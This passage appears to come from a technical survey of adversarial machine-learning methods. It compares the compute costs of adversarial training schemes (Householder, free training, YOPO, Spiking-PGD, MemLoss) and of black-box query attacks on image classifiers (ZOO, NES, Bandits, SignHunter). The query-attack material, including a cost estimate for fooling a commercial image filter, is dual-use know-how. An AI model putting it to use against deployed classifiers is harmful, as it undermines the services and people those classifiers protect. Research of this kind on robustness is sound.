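Johnson and Rim's main aim was a cheaper substitute for adversarial training, and for this they don't use the input directions ψ_ℓ at all. They use the matching output directions,

φ_ℓ = W_L … W_(ℓ+1)(σz_ℓ − z_ℓ)

which take only forward computation. If every layer after ℓ were linear, φ_ℓ would be the change in the logits caused by the ReLU at layer ℓ. During training, they add a random multiple of φ_ℓ, between −1 and 1, to the logits and penalise the network if its prediction changes. They scale the sum of these penalties to 1% of the ordinary loss. The network never sees a perturbed image, and the method has no perturbation budget to set.

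An epoch of this training, meaning one pass through the training images, took 12.7 seconds on an RTX 3090 GPU. PGD training with K steps took about

5.4 + 2.65K seconds

per epoch, where 5.4 seconds is the time for ordinary training. The new method therefore costs as much as 2.8 PGD steps, and an epoch takes less than an eighth as long as with 40 steps. One-step training schemes are cheaper still. Johnson and Rim also trained from 25 random starting points and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. Those 25 runs together take 318 seconds per epoch, nearly three times as long as a single run of 40-step PGD training.

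They then attacked each model with AutoAttack. The PGD models had trained with a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.075.

| Relative ℓ2 budget | No defence | Householder training | PGD-3 training | PGD-40 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
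| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At a budget of 0.01, the undefended model does about as well as the defended ones, so the attack is too weak there to separate good defences from bad ones. The equal results at small budgets, which Johnson and Rim regard as their main finding, are therefore less informative than the results at larger budgets. At 0.15, Householder training falls 15.7 percentage points short of 40-step PGD training but still achieves nearly three quarters of PGD training's improvement over no defence. The robustness also seems genuine, because adversarial examples made on other models were less effective against the Householder model than examples made on it directly. This is the usual pattern when a defence doesn't merely hide its gradients.

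By the timing formula, three-step PGD training takes 13.4 seconds per epoch, only 5% longer than Householder training, and gives 12 points more accuracy at a budget of 0.15. Householder training does worse against ℓ∞ attacks. With ε = 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it kept 12.6% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for three-step and 47.8% for 40-step PGD training.

All the digit results come from one small architecture on MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that they carry over to higher-resolution images. The number of directions grows with the network's depth, not with the size of its input, so for larger images about seven vectors would have to describe a much larger space of possible perturbations. Johnson and Rim suggest that the same two operations, taking a layer's correction and passing it through the remaining linear maps, could extend to the attention layers of language models,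 but they leave open whether the resulting directions would be related to attacks.

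## How much can be saved by reusing computation between steps?

An iterative attack runs the network repeatedly on almost the same input, so much of each pass repeats the one before. Researchers have tried to avoid this repetition by reusing layer outputs, gradients or finished adversarial examples. In adversarial training, this has cut running time by a factor of up to seven, because every training step already includes a backward pass that the attack can share. An attack on a trained model has no such pass to share, and the published savings for these attacks leave out most of the backward work.

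### How little changes between steps

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured the repetition in ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. For each layer they compared its input at step t, written a_t, with its input at the previous step:

relative change = ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖ / ‖a_t‖

The table gives the change for three of the 18 layers they list, in an ordinary network and in an adversarially trained one.

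| Change between steps | Ordinary: layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Adversarially trained: layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 24.1% | 46.7% | 1.2% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Second | 0.9% | 14.3% | 32.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Fifth | 0.7% | 8.8% | 9.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Tenth | 0.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Later layers change more at first and take longer to settle. In the adversarially trained network, every layer changes by 1% or less per step from the fifth change onwards.

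In Hou and colleagues' figures for the ordinary network, the gradient with respect to a layer's output was still changing by more than 40% per step at the tenth change in 11 of the 18 layers. This contradicts their description of the gradients as settling quickly too. In the adversarially trained network, the largest change was about 20%. Old activations are therefore much safer to reuse than old gradients, at least on an undefended model.

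### Spiking-PGD

Hou and colleagues' attack, Spiking-PGD, recomputes a layer only if the relative change in its input reaches a threshold ρ. Otherwise it reuses the layer's output from the previous step. The rule applies to linear layers, such as convolutions, which account for nearly all the operations.

For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (2, −1), and the threshold ρ is 2%. At the first step the input is (3, 4), and the attack computes and stores the output (11, 2). At the second step the input is (3.04, 3.97), a change of 1%. This is below the threshold, so the attack reuses (11, 2) instead of computing the correct output, (10.98, 2.11). At the third step the input is (3.44, 3.67), a change of 9.9%, so the attack computes the new output, (10.78, 3.21).

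Reuse causes a problem in the backward pass. Automatic differentiation treats a stored output as a constant that doesn't depend on the layer's current input, so it returns a gradient of zero. If the attack reuses the first layer's output, no gradient reaches the image at all. Spiking-PGD therefore replaces the zero with a surrogate, the gradient that the layer would have passed back if the attack had computed it. Suppose that at the second step the later layers pass back the gradient (0.5, −1). The surrogate multiplies it by the transposed weights:

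Wᵀ(0.5, −1) = (0.5 − 2, 1 + 1) = (−1.5, 2)

For a linear layer this is exactly what the chain rule gives, because W doesn't depend on the input. The remaining error comes from the slightly outdated outputs, which affect the slopes of the later nonlinear functions and the loss. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the surrogate made the attack much stronger, especially when it reused many outputs.

If the threshold lets the first layer reuse its output, the second layer receives exactly the same input as before, so it and every later layer reuse their outputs too. The attack then gets the same gradient as at the previous step. In the ordinary network, the first layer's input changes least, by 0.7% to 1.2% on average, while every other layer's input changes by at least 1.9%. Going by these averages, with a single threshold the network would recompute either every layer or none, although individual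 images may behave differently.

The attack may also never recompute a stored output, because the rule, as written, compares each input with the one at the previous step, not with the one for which the attack last computed an output. Ten changes of 1% in the same direction would each stay below a 2% threshold, but the stored output would then come from an input about 10% different from the current one.

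### Results at the same reported cost

Hou and colleagues compared Spiking-PGD with PGD, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, a variant of I-FGSM that uses momentum, carrying earlier gradients into each step. They attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and measured computation as a percentage of that used by 20 full steps. They reduced computation by raising ρ in Spiking-PGD and by taking fewer steps in the other attacks.

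At every amount of computation Hou and colleagues plotted, Spiking-PGD lowered the classifier's accuracy more than the other three attacks did, and its lead was largest when computation was low. MI-FGSM came second but weakened sharply with fewer steps. Spiking-PGD also did better with smaller perturbation budgets, which change the activations less. The 2026 conference version added AutoAttack, which was strong with plenty of computation but weaker than all the others when given the same amount.

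Spiking-PGD was also tested on Cora and Citeseer, two networks of papers linked by citations. The attacker changes links to mislead a model that classifies the papers, and the full attack takes 200 steps. Spiking-PGD was stronger than PGD at most levels of computation, again with the clearest lead at low levels.

Part of Spiking-PGD's lead may come from step sizes. Hou and colleagues kept the other attacks' original settings except for the number of steps. With a step size of 2/255, for example, two I-FGSM steps can move a pixel by at most 4/255, half of a limit of 8/255. Spiking-PGD takes all 20 steps however little computation it is allowed, even if many of them reuse an old gradient, so it can always reach the limit. PGD with fewer but longer steps would have been a better comparison.

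### What the cost figure leaves out

For Spiking-PGD, cost means the share of the network's full-precision operations that the attack carries out. This share can't include the surrogate's work. The surrogate multiplies by the transposed weights in every layer at every step, and a backward pass for the input gradient takes about as many operations as a forward pass. Counting those multiplications would keep the share above about 50%, yet Hou and colleagues report figures as low as 14.3%.

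Leaving out the backward passes changes the comparison considerably. When the reported computation is 30%, PGD takes 6 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. Spiking-PGD does the equivalent of 6 forward passes but still runs 20 backward passes, for a total of 26, which is enough computation for 13 steps of PGD. Even an attack that reused every output after the first step would need about as much computation as 10 steps of PGD.

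When every layer reuses its output from the previous step, the gradient is also unchanged, so the attack could store the gradient and skip the backward pass. The published algorithm doesn't do this.

The number of operations saved is also a poor guide to the time saved. The attack has to store each layer's previous input and output, then read them back to measure the change, which increases memory use and data traffic. If images in the same batch need different layers recomputed, a GPU saves little time by skipping layers for some images unless the software regroups the batch.

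Reuse can save real time in a suitable network. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks Through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, attack spiking neural networks, which process each input over a series of timesteps and build up an internal charge during the first few. Their attack computes this warm-up in advance and reuses it. Together with a change to how it backpropagates through the timesteps, this cut the attack's running time by up to 56.6%, with a similar success rate. (Spiking-PGD attacks ordinary networks and borrows only the idea of a threshold.)

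Hou and colleagues suggest extending their method to black-box attacks that estimate gradients from repeated queries. An outside attacker can't store the layers of a model they can't access, although a developer testing their own model could. But the gradient estimates depend on small differences between outputs, and a threshold that ignores small changes would set many of them to zero.

### Adversarial training with Spiking-PGD

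Adversarial training would benefit most from an attack that needs less computation, because it attacks every training image in every epoch. Hou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with Spiking-PGD, using either a constant threshold or one that fell from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs at a rate set by a parameter λ. The last column of the table is an estimate that adds the full backward pass at every step.

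| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported attack cost | Cost including backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary PGD) | 80.2% | 48.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Constant, 0.025 | 80.5% | 48.8% | 45% | 73% |
| Constant, 0.05 | 86.5% | 37.6% | 14% | 57% |
| Falling, λ = 1 | 85.3% | 43.7% | 28% | 64% |
| Falling, λ = 2 | 82.3% | 47.5% | 44% | 72% |
| Falling, λ = 3 | 81.1% | 48.9% | 56% | 78% |

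According to the paper's abstract, the method achieves comparable performance at 30% of the original computational budget. According to its text, λ = 2 uses less than 30% of the computation, but its table lists 44% for that setting. The falling schedule that did use less than 30% lost five percentage points of robust accuracy. The runs that matched ordinary training needed at least 45% of the computation by the reported measure and about 73% with the backward passes included, a saving of roughly a quarter.

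With a constant threshold of 0.05, the attack seems to compute every layer at the first step and none afterwards. This would explain why it reportedly uses 14.2857% of the full computation, which is one seventh to every digit given in the table. All seven steps would then follow the same gradient, so the attack would effectively have only one step. The low robust accuracy is consistent with this.

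### "Free" adversarial training

The larger savings in training date from 2019, when two groups found ways for the attack and the weight update to share backward passes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the backward pass that every training step already runs to get the weight gradients. Extending that pass one layer further, back to the image, also gives the input gradient for very little extra computation.

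Their method, "free" adversarial training, uses both gradients at once. It runs the network forward and backward on the perturbed images x + δ, updates the weights, and then updates the perturbation:

δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)

One pass allows only one update of δ, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. To keep the total number of training steps the same, it divides the number of epochs by m. Each gradient is slightly out of date when the attack uses it, since the weights have just changed.

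On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for adversarial training with PGD-7. The free model scored 46.8% under a PGD-20 attack and 86.0% on clean images, while the PGD-7 model scored 45.8% and 87.3%. Repeating each batch more times lowered clean accuracy, from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10.

The method worked less well on ImageNet. With ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, a ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 kept 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100, while one trained with PGD-2 kept 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long to train. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed this gap by applying free training to a larger network, ResNet-152, which took 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50 did with the same method.

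Sharing gradients can also make training unstable. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that simply recycling them had this effect, probably because the network normalised its activations differently when generating examples and when training on them. The technique is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models this way. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) use the input gradient from the weight update to adjust the attack's step size, to guard against catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness.

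### Freezing the gradient above the first layer

The other scheme from 2019, YOPO, comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*. They derived it from optimal control theory, but the chain rule is enough to explain it. The perturbation δ enters the network only through the first layer, f₀, so

input gradient = (derivative of f₀ at x + δ)ᵀ · p

where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Nearly all the work goes into computing p. YOPO computes it with a full forward and backward pass, holds it fixed for n small steps that involve only the first layer, then computes it again. YOPO-m-n does this m times, so YOPO-5-2 takes ten steps with five full passes in each direction, where PGD-10 needs ten. It also adds up the weight gradients from its full passes and uses them for the weight update.

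If the first layer, f₀, is a plain convolution, the n inner steps amount to one step n times as long, apart from clipping. The derivative of a convolution is the same for every input, so with p fixed, all the steps point in the same direction. Their directions can differ only if f₀ includes a nonlinear function.

How long p can stay fixed depends on how fast it changes. In Hou and colleagues' measurements, gradients in the adversarially trained network changed by at most about 20% per step after the first change. This suits YOPO, which is designed to train such networks. An attacker who froze p on an ordinary network would probably lose more attack strength.

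Zhang and colleagues found that YOPO reached accuracy comparable to PGD training in a fifth to a quarter of the GPU time. On handwritten digits, YOPO took 250 seconds to reach a level that took PGD-40 training more than 1,250 seconds. Halving the number of full passes can't explain a fivefold gain over PGD-10, so some of the gain must come from other sources, such as needing fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues point out that free training is essentially YOPO-m-1, except that free training updates the weights after every pass and YOPO waits until it has finished with the batch. In their measurements, YOPO took about two thirds of free training's GPU time. The two methods are about equally robust. With the same architecture and batch size, Shafahi and colleagues got 48.03% accuracy against PGD-20 from free training, and the best published YOPO result was 47.98%.

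### Recycling finished adversarial examples

Ordinary adversarial training discards its adversarial examples after one use. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next to speed up training. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) also keep old examples, but for a different purpose. They argue that a network trained on the current epoch's examples may become vulnerable again to those from the previous epoch.

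MemLoss adds a term to the training loss for each image's adversarial example from the previous epoch, x″:

β′ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x″)) · (1 − p_y(x″))

KL measures how much the network's predictions on x″ differ from those on the clean image x. The last factor gives more weight to old examples on which the network assigns a low probability to the right label. β′ sets the weight of the whole term.

The method saves no computation on the attack, because it still runs PGD-10 on every image to make new examples, but it does improve the trained model. Mahdi and colleagues added it to TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between predictions on clean and adversarial images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.8% to 49.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.0% to 24.2% on CIFAR-100. They stored only one old example per image, partly to limit memory and partly because storing more didn't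 help.

The next table shows how many full passes each method makes on one batch over ten perturbation steps. The row for Spiking-PGD uses the constant threshold of 0.025.

| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Spiking-PGD, 10 steps | about 5.5 | 11 | 1 |
| YOPO-5-2 | 5, plus first-layer steps | 5, plus first-layer steps | 1 |
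| Free, m = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TRADES with PGD-10 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| TRADES with MemLoss | 13 | 13 | 1 |

Free training makes nearly as many backward passes as PGD-10, but it gets ten weight updates from them, so no pass serves the attack alone. YOPO replaces half of PGD-10's attack passes with steps through one layer. Both methods share passes between the attack and the weight update, which doesn't help someone attacking a finished model, because its weights no longer change. That attacker could still use YOPO's technique of holding a gradient fixed over several steps.

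### Fewer gradients for sparse attacks

A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but may change them a lot. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) chooses those pixels using the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. Computing the Jacobian takes a separate backward pass for each class, and JSMA then compares pixels in pairs.

*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Jacobian with two gradients. It constructs two target outputs for the network, one that lowers the score of the current class and one that also raises all the other scores. The gradient of the loss for each target shows which pixels would move the network's output towards it. The attack rescales the two gradients, adds them and changes the pixels with the largest totals. It may repeat this for about √N likely wrong classes, where N is the total number of classes,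 and stops at the first success. The number of backward passes therefore depends on how many classes it tries, but it no longer needs one for every class in the Jacobian.

The attacks on ResNet-18 changed 8 pixels per CIFAR image (about 0.8% of the total) and 196 per ImageNet image (about 0.4%), and ran on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

| Dataset | ASR, JSMA | ASR, FastJSMA | Time per image, JSMA | Time per image, FastJSMA |
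|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.8% | 44.0% | 11.8 ms | 0.34 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 61.2 ms | 0.75 ms |
| ImageNet | out of memory | 54.9% | – | 7.9 ms |

FastJSMA was 35 times as fast as the original JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100, and its success rate was no lower. A weighted version of JSMA had higher success rates, 51.6% on CIFAR-10 and 49.8% on CIFAR-100, but was nearly as slow as the original. Changing random pixels produced errors on 7.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 15.3% of CIFAR-100 images. These rates cover all test images, so they may include some that the network already misclassified before the attack.

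The speedup reflects JSMA's inefficiency as much as FastJSMA's improvements. For each pixel, JSMA's formula uses only two numbers from the Jacobian, the derivative of one class's score and the sum of the derivatives of all the others. A backward pass can differentiate a sum of scores with no more computation than a single score, so two passes would give both numbers exactly, without FastJSMA's approximation. The memory failure on ImageNet is probably due more to the pairs of colour values than to the Jacobian. The Jacobian for one image takes about 0.6 GB in standard precision, but the image's 150,528 colour values form 11 billion pairs, and storing one number for each pair would take 45 GB.

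## How many extra forward passes replace one backward pass?

Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient by perturbing the input slightly and measuring the change in loss. Each forward pass gives one loss value, and the gradient has d coordinates, so estimating all of them takes about d forward passes. Backpropagation computes them with one forward and one backward pass. Zeroth-order methods therefore suit attackers who can't run a backward pass or who need only a rough gradient direction.

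### One coordinate at a time

The most direct estimate moves one coordinate by a small amount h in each direction. Write f for the attacked loss and eᵢ for the vector with 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. Then

ĝᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Estimating the full gradient takes 2d forward passes, or 536,406 for Inception v3. A one-sided version compares every f(x + heᵢ) with the same f(x), so it takes only d + 1 passes, but its error shrinks in proportion to h rather than h². In both versions, if h is too small, rounding errors exceed the difference between two almost equal losses.

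*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) builds an attack on the two-sided formula. At each step, it uses 256 forward passes to estimate the gradient for 128 randomly chosen coordinates, then updates only those coordinates. It minimises nearly the same function as the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the model's prediction, so comparing the two attacks shows the effect of estimating the gradient instead of computing it by backpropagation.

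ZOO came close to the white-box attack's success rates but needed far more computation. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 96.8% of the time and took about 4 minutes per attack, compared with 100% and 10 seconds for the white-box attack. On MNIST, it succeeded 98.9% of the time and took three times as long as the white-box attack. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images, compared with 100% for the white-box attack, and its perturbations were about three times as large. Each attack took up to 384,000 forward passes, or about 20 minutes.

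### Random directions

The attacker can instead move every coordinate at once, along a random direction u. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used natural evolution strategies (NES), which averages over k such directions:

ĝ = (1/k) Σ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ

Each coordinate of uᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution, and σ is a small step. The fraction estimates the slope of the loss along uᵢ. Estimating the slopes for k directions takes 2k forward passes, or k + 1 in a one-sided version. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses the same formula but sets each coordinate of uᵢ to +1 or −1 at random. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned it into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

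If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the direction is (1, 1, −1), the slope along that direction is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. Multiplying the direction by the slope gives the estimate (0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which has two of its three signs wrong and a cosine similarity of 0.21 with the gradient. Four directions have entries of 1 or −1, counting opposite ones once, and averaging the estimates from all four gives the exact gradient.

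### Exact slopes from forward-mode differentiation

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the slope along u exactly in one augmented forward pass. Forward-mode differentiation computes each intermediate value together with its rate of change as the input moves along u. If a layer computes Wx, the rate of change ẋ becomes Wẋ. A ReLU passes the rate on if the unit is active and sets it to zero otherwise. The rate of change at the output is ∇f · u, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a step size.

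In *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022), Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues multiply this slope by u to get the forward gradient, (∇f · u)u. They prove that its average over random directions is the true gradient if the coordinates of u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

The augmented pass performs each matrix product twice, so it takes about as many operations as two forward passes. FGSM's exact gradient takes about the same number but supplies all d derivatives instead of one slope, so forward mode saves only memory in an attack. Baydin and colleagues say that forward mode typically takes 1 to 3 times as long as the original program and backpropagation 5 to 10 times as long, but those figures cover programs in general, not attacks that skip the weight gradients.

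| Method | Computation, in forward passes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate differences, two-sided | 2d | One forward pass |
| k random directions, two-sided | 2k | One forward pass |
| k random directions, one-sided | k + 1 | One forward pass |
| k forward gradients | about 2k | Up to two forward passes |
| Backpropagation | about 2 | One forward pass plus stored activations |

The memory figures assume that the attacker evaluates one direction at a time. Running many in a batch is faster but multiplies the memory.

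### How accurate is an average of k directions?

If the gradient g is scaled to length 1, the slope along a Gaussian direction uᵢ is aᵢ = uᵢ · g. The gradient estimate is the average of the vectors aᵢuᵢ. Its component along g is the average of aᵢ², which is about 1, so its cosine similarity with g is about 1 divided by the estimate's length.

The squared length is 1/k² times the sum of aᵢaⱼ(uᵢ · uⱼ) over all pairs of i and j. When i and j differ, the term averages 1, because aᵢuᵢ has mean g, and there are k(k − 1) such terms. When they are the same, the term is aᵢ²‖uᵢ‖². The component of uᵢ along g contributes E[a⁴] = 3 to its average and the other d − 1 components contribute 1 each, for a total of d + 2. Therefore

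average squared length = (k(k − 1) + k(d + 2)) / k² = (k + d + 1) / k

cosine similarity ≈ √(k / (k + d + 1))

For a single direction, this agrees with an error formula that Shukla and Shin (2023) derive for general random directions in *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation for Optimization Algorithms*. The formula gives a smaller error for SPSA's ±1 directions, with d − 1 in place of d + 1, but the difference is negligible for images.

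Solving for k gives the number of directions an attacker needs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528.

| Cosine similarity | Directions, CIFAR-10 | Directions, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 1,520 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 6,272 |
| 0.4 | 585 | 28,672 |
| 0.7 | 2,952 | 144,626 |

Reaching a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the true gradient takes about 0.19d random directions. With one-sided differences, this requires 586 forward passes for the CIFAR-10 image and 28,673 for the ImageNet image. Two-sided differences require almost twice as many. Gradient prediction reached about the same similarity on Qwen2.5-3B using part of one forward pass. Matching that on a 100-token prompt, which has 204,800 embedding coordinates, would take about 39,000 random directions.

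Because random directions overlap, they are also less efficient than coordinate differences when the attacker wants high accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 3,072 Gaussian directions give an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true gradient, while 3,072 coordinate directions recover the whole gradient. A least-squares fit corrects for the overlap. *Prior Convictions* proves that this fit is the best estimate for an attacker without prior knowledge of the gradient, and that NES nearly matches it when k is much smaller than d. An attacker therefore needs prior knowledge of the gradient to reduce the number of passes any further.

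### Why attacks succeed with poor estimates

The NES attack on Inception v3 used 50 forward passes per step, two for each of 25 directions. With 268,203 coordinates, the formula gives a cosine similarity of about 0.01 between the estimated and true gradients. Yet the attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen target label for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with ε = 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

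Such weak steps can work because each uses new random directions, so their errors are independent and partly cancel when the steps are added. If the gradient stayed the same for 231 steps, without clipping, the combined estimate would draw on 5,775 directions and have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the gradient. The gradient does change, but slowly. *Prior Convictions* measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients in its ImageNet attacks.

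Shukla and Shin also point out that the inner product of a forward gradient with the true gradient is (∇f · u)², which is never negative. A sufficiently small step along the forward gradient therefore won't move the loss in the wrong direction, though it may barely help.

The attack also needs fewer queries because it only has to cross a decision boundary, not find the highest loss within the budget. In 2018, one commercial image filter charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. Under that pricing, the median NES attack would have cost about $22. The median rose to 49,624 queries when the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, and to 2.7 million when it returned only the label.

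Attacks on defended models need much better gradient estimates. Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8/255, and its accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. For another adversarially trained classifier, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. That SPSA attack ran for up to 40 steps with a batch of 8,192 at each, so an image on which it failed took at least 327,680 forward passes. One-sided coordinate differences would have closely approximated the full gradient at all 40 steps with about 123,000 passes. Both papers used SPSA to check whether the defence merely hid its gradients, and the amount of computation matters less for that purpose.

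### Narrowing the search

An attacker who knows roughly where the gradient lies can search a smaller space. Suppose the random directions all lie in a space of r dimensions, and let ρ be the fraction of the gradient's length that falls inside it. The cosine similarity is then about

ρ · √(k / (k + r + 1))

For an ImageNet image, a gradient estimate from 100 random directions in the full space has a cosine similarity of 0.026 with the true gradient. Coarse perturbations of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, enlarged to the size of the image, have only 3,072 dimensions. If this smaller space captures half of the gradient's length, 100 directions give a similarity of 0.089, more than three times as high. The restriction helps only if the space captures more of the gradient than a random space of the same size, which would capture about 14% of the length and give 0.025, slightly worse than no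 restriction.

Coarse patterns suit images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. ZOO used the 32 by 32 space for its untargeted ImageNet attacks. For the harder task of making Inception v3 label a bagel as a grand piano, it enlarged the space in stages. That attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million forward passes. Without the staged enlargement, it had not succeeded when it reached its limit of 20,000 rounds.

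Bandits, the attack that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Prior Convictions*, combines coarse patterns with a memory of earlier steps. It keeps an estimate v of the gradient and corrects it with two queries at a time:

v ← v + λ · [f(x + η(v + ζu)) − f(x + η(v − ζu))] / (ηζ) · u

Here λ, η and ζ are step sizes. The two queries test whether adding a small multiple of u to v would improve v. The attack then moves the image along the sign of v and keeps v for the next step. With the coarse-pattern prior, u has one value for each square tile of pixels. The table gives results for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries.

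| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, all successes | Average queries, images NES also fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, memory only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, memory and tiles | 95.4% | 1,117 | 703 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because the other averages include harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the full version of Bandits used about 40% as many queries as NES.

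SignHunter, an attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates the signs of the gradient and ignores its magnitudes. It starts with a vector of signs, flips them in progressively smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that increases the loss. Each test takes one query. If the loss were exactly linear, working down to single coordinates would recover all d signs in about 2d queries. The early tests can bring large gains when neighbouring coordinates share a sign.

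White-box access allows an even narrower search. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025) trains networks using directions made by multiplying random vectors by the next layer's transposed weights. In the paper's small networks, about ten directions captured most of the gradient with respect to a layer's outputs. Restricting the search to ten gave a training accuracy of 32.4%, compared with 31.1% for the unrestricted version and 27.5% for a single direction, which left out too much of the gradient. But a backward pass also multiplies by transposed weights, so an attacker who uses this method avoids less of that computation.

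### Attacks in latent space

The most recent comparison, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), replaces hand-made patterns with a diffusion model. It perturbs the model's latent, the compressed representation from which the model produces an image. The method runs the photograph backward through the last five denoising steps, then forward again. A query attack adjusts the latent before the first step and after every step, which makes six rounds of up to 60 or 120 queries each.

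The experiment tested each of eleven classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their average accuracy was 89.4% without an attack, and the table gives their average accuracy under attack. ZOsignSGD is the one-sided version of the random-direction estimate, followed by a sign step.

| Attack on the latent | Up to 360 queries per image | Up to 720 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
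| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |

At 720 queries, all four attacks left average accuracy below the 17.7% left by the strongest transfer attack tested, which makes its examples on other models. Bandits was the weakest of the four here, although it had clearly beaten NES on pixels. One possible reason is that the latent space already removes much of the repetition between neighbouring pixels that Bandits relies on. ZOsignSGD may do well because it gets almost twice as many directions as NES from the same number of queries.

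Adding prior knowledge helped more than changing the estimator. Chen and colleagues also used the diffusion model to push each image towards the label the classifier ranked second, which took one extra query per step. This reduced the classifier's accuracy under ZOsignSGD from 12.1% to as low as 6.1%, but also lowered image quality.

These results can't be compared directly with those for ε = 8/255, because the attack bounds the change in the latent, not in the pixels. ZOsignSGD also reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained models from 83.2% to 9.6%, but a defence against small pixel changes won't necessarily work against larger, natural-looking ones. The query counts don't include the diffusion model's computation, such as the decoding step before every query. Since the study compares its attacks with other black-box methods, it doesn't show how much stronger they would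 have been with exact gradients.

### Wasteful or underexplored?

Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free optimisers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. Shukla and Shin compared forward gradients with checkpointed backpropagation and found that forward gradients do best when a long computation depends on few unknowns. When recovering a handful of coefficients from a long simulation, forward gradients needed one to three orders of magnitude less memory but took as long or longer to reach a solution. They were not competitive for a neural network, which had many unknowns and a short computation. Most image attacks resemble the neural network case, with thousands of coordinates and at most a few hundred layers.

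*Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, argues that zeroth-order methods are "underexplored, not underpowered". It attributes their poor reputation largely to estimating every coordinate in the full space, and recommends searching smaller spaces and designing software around forward passes. It also recommends comparing zeroth-order methods with forward gradients, which have no finite-difference error. None of the ten recent papers it reviewed made that comparison.

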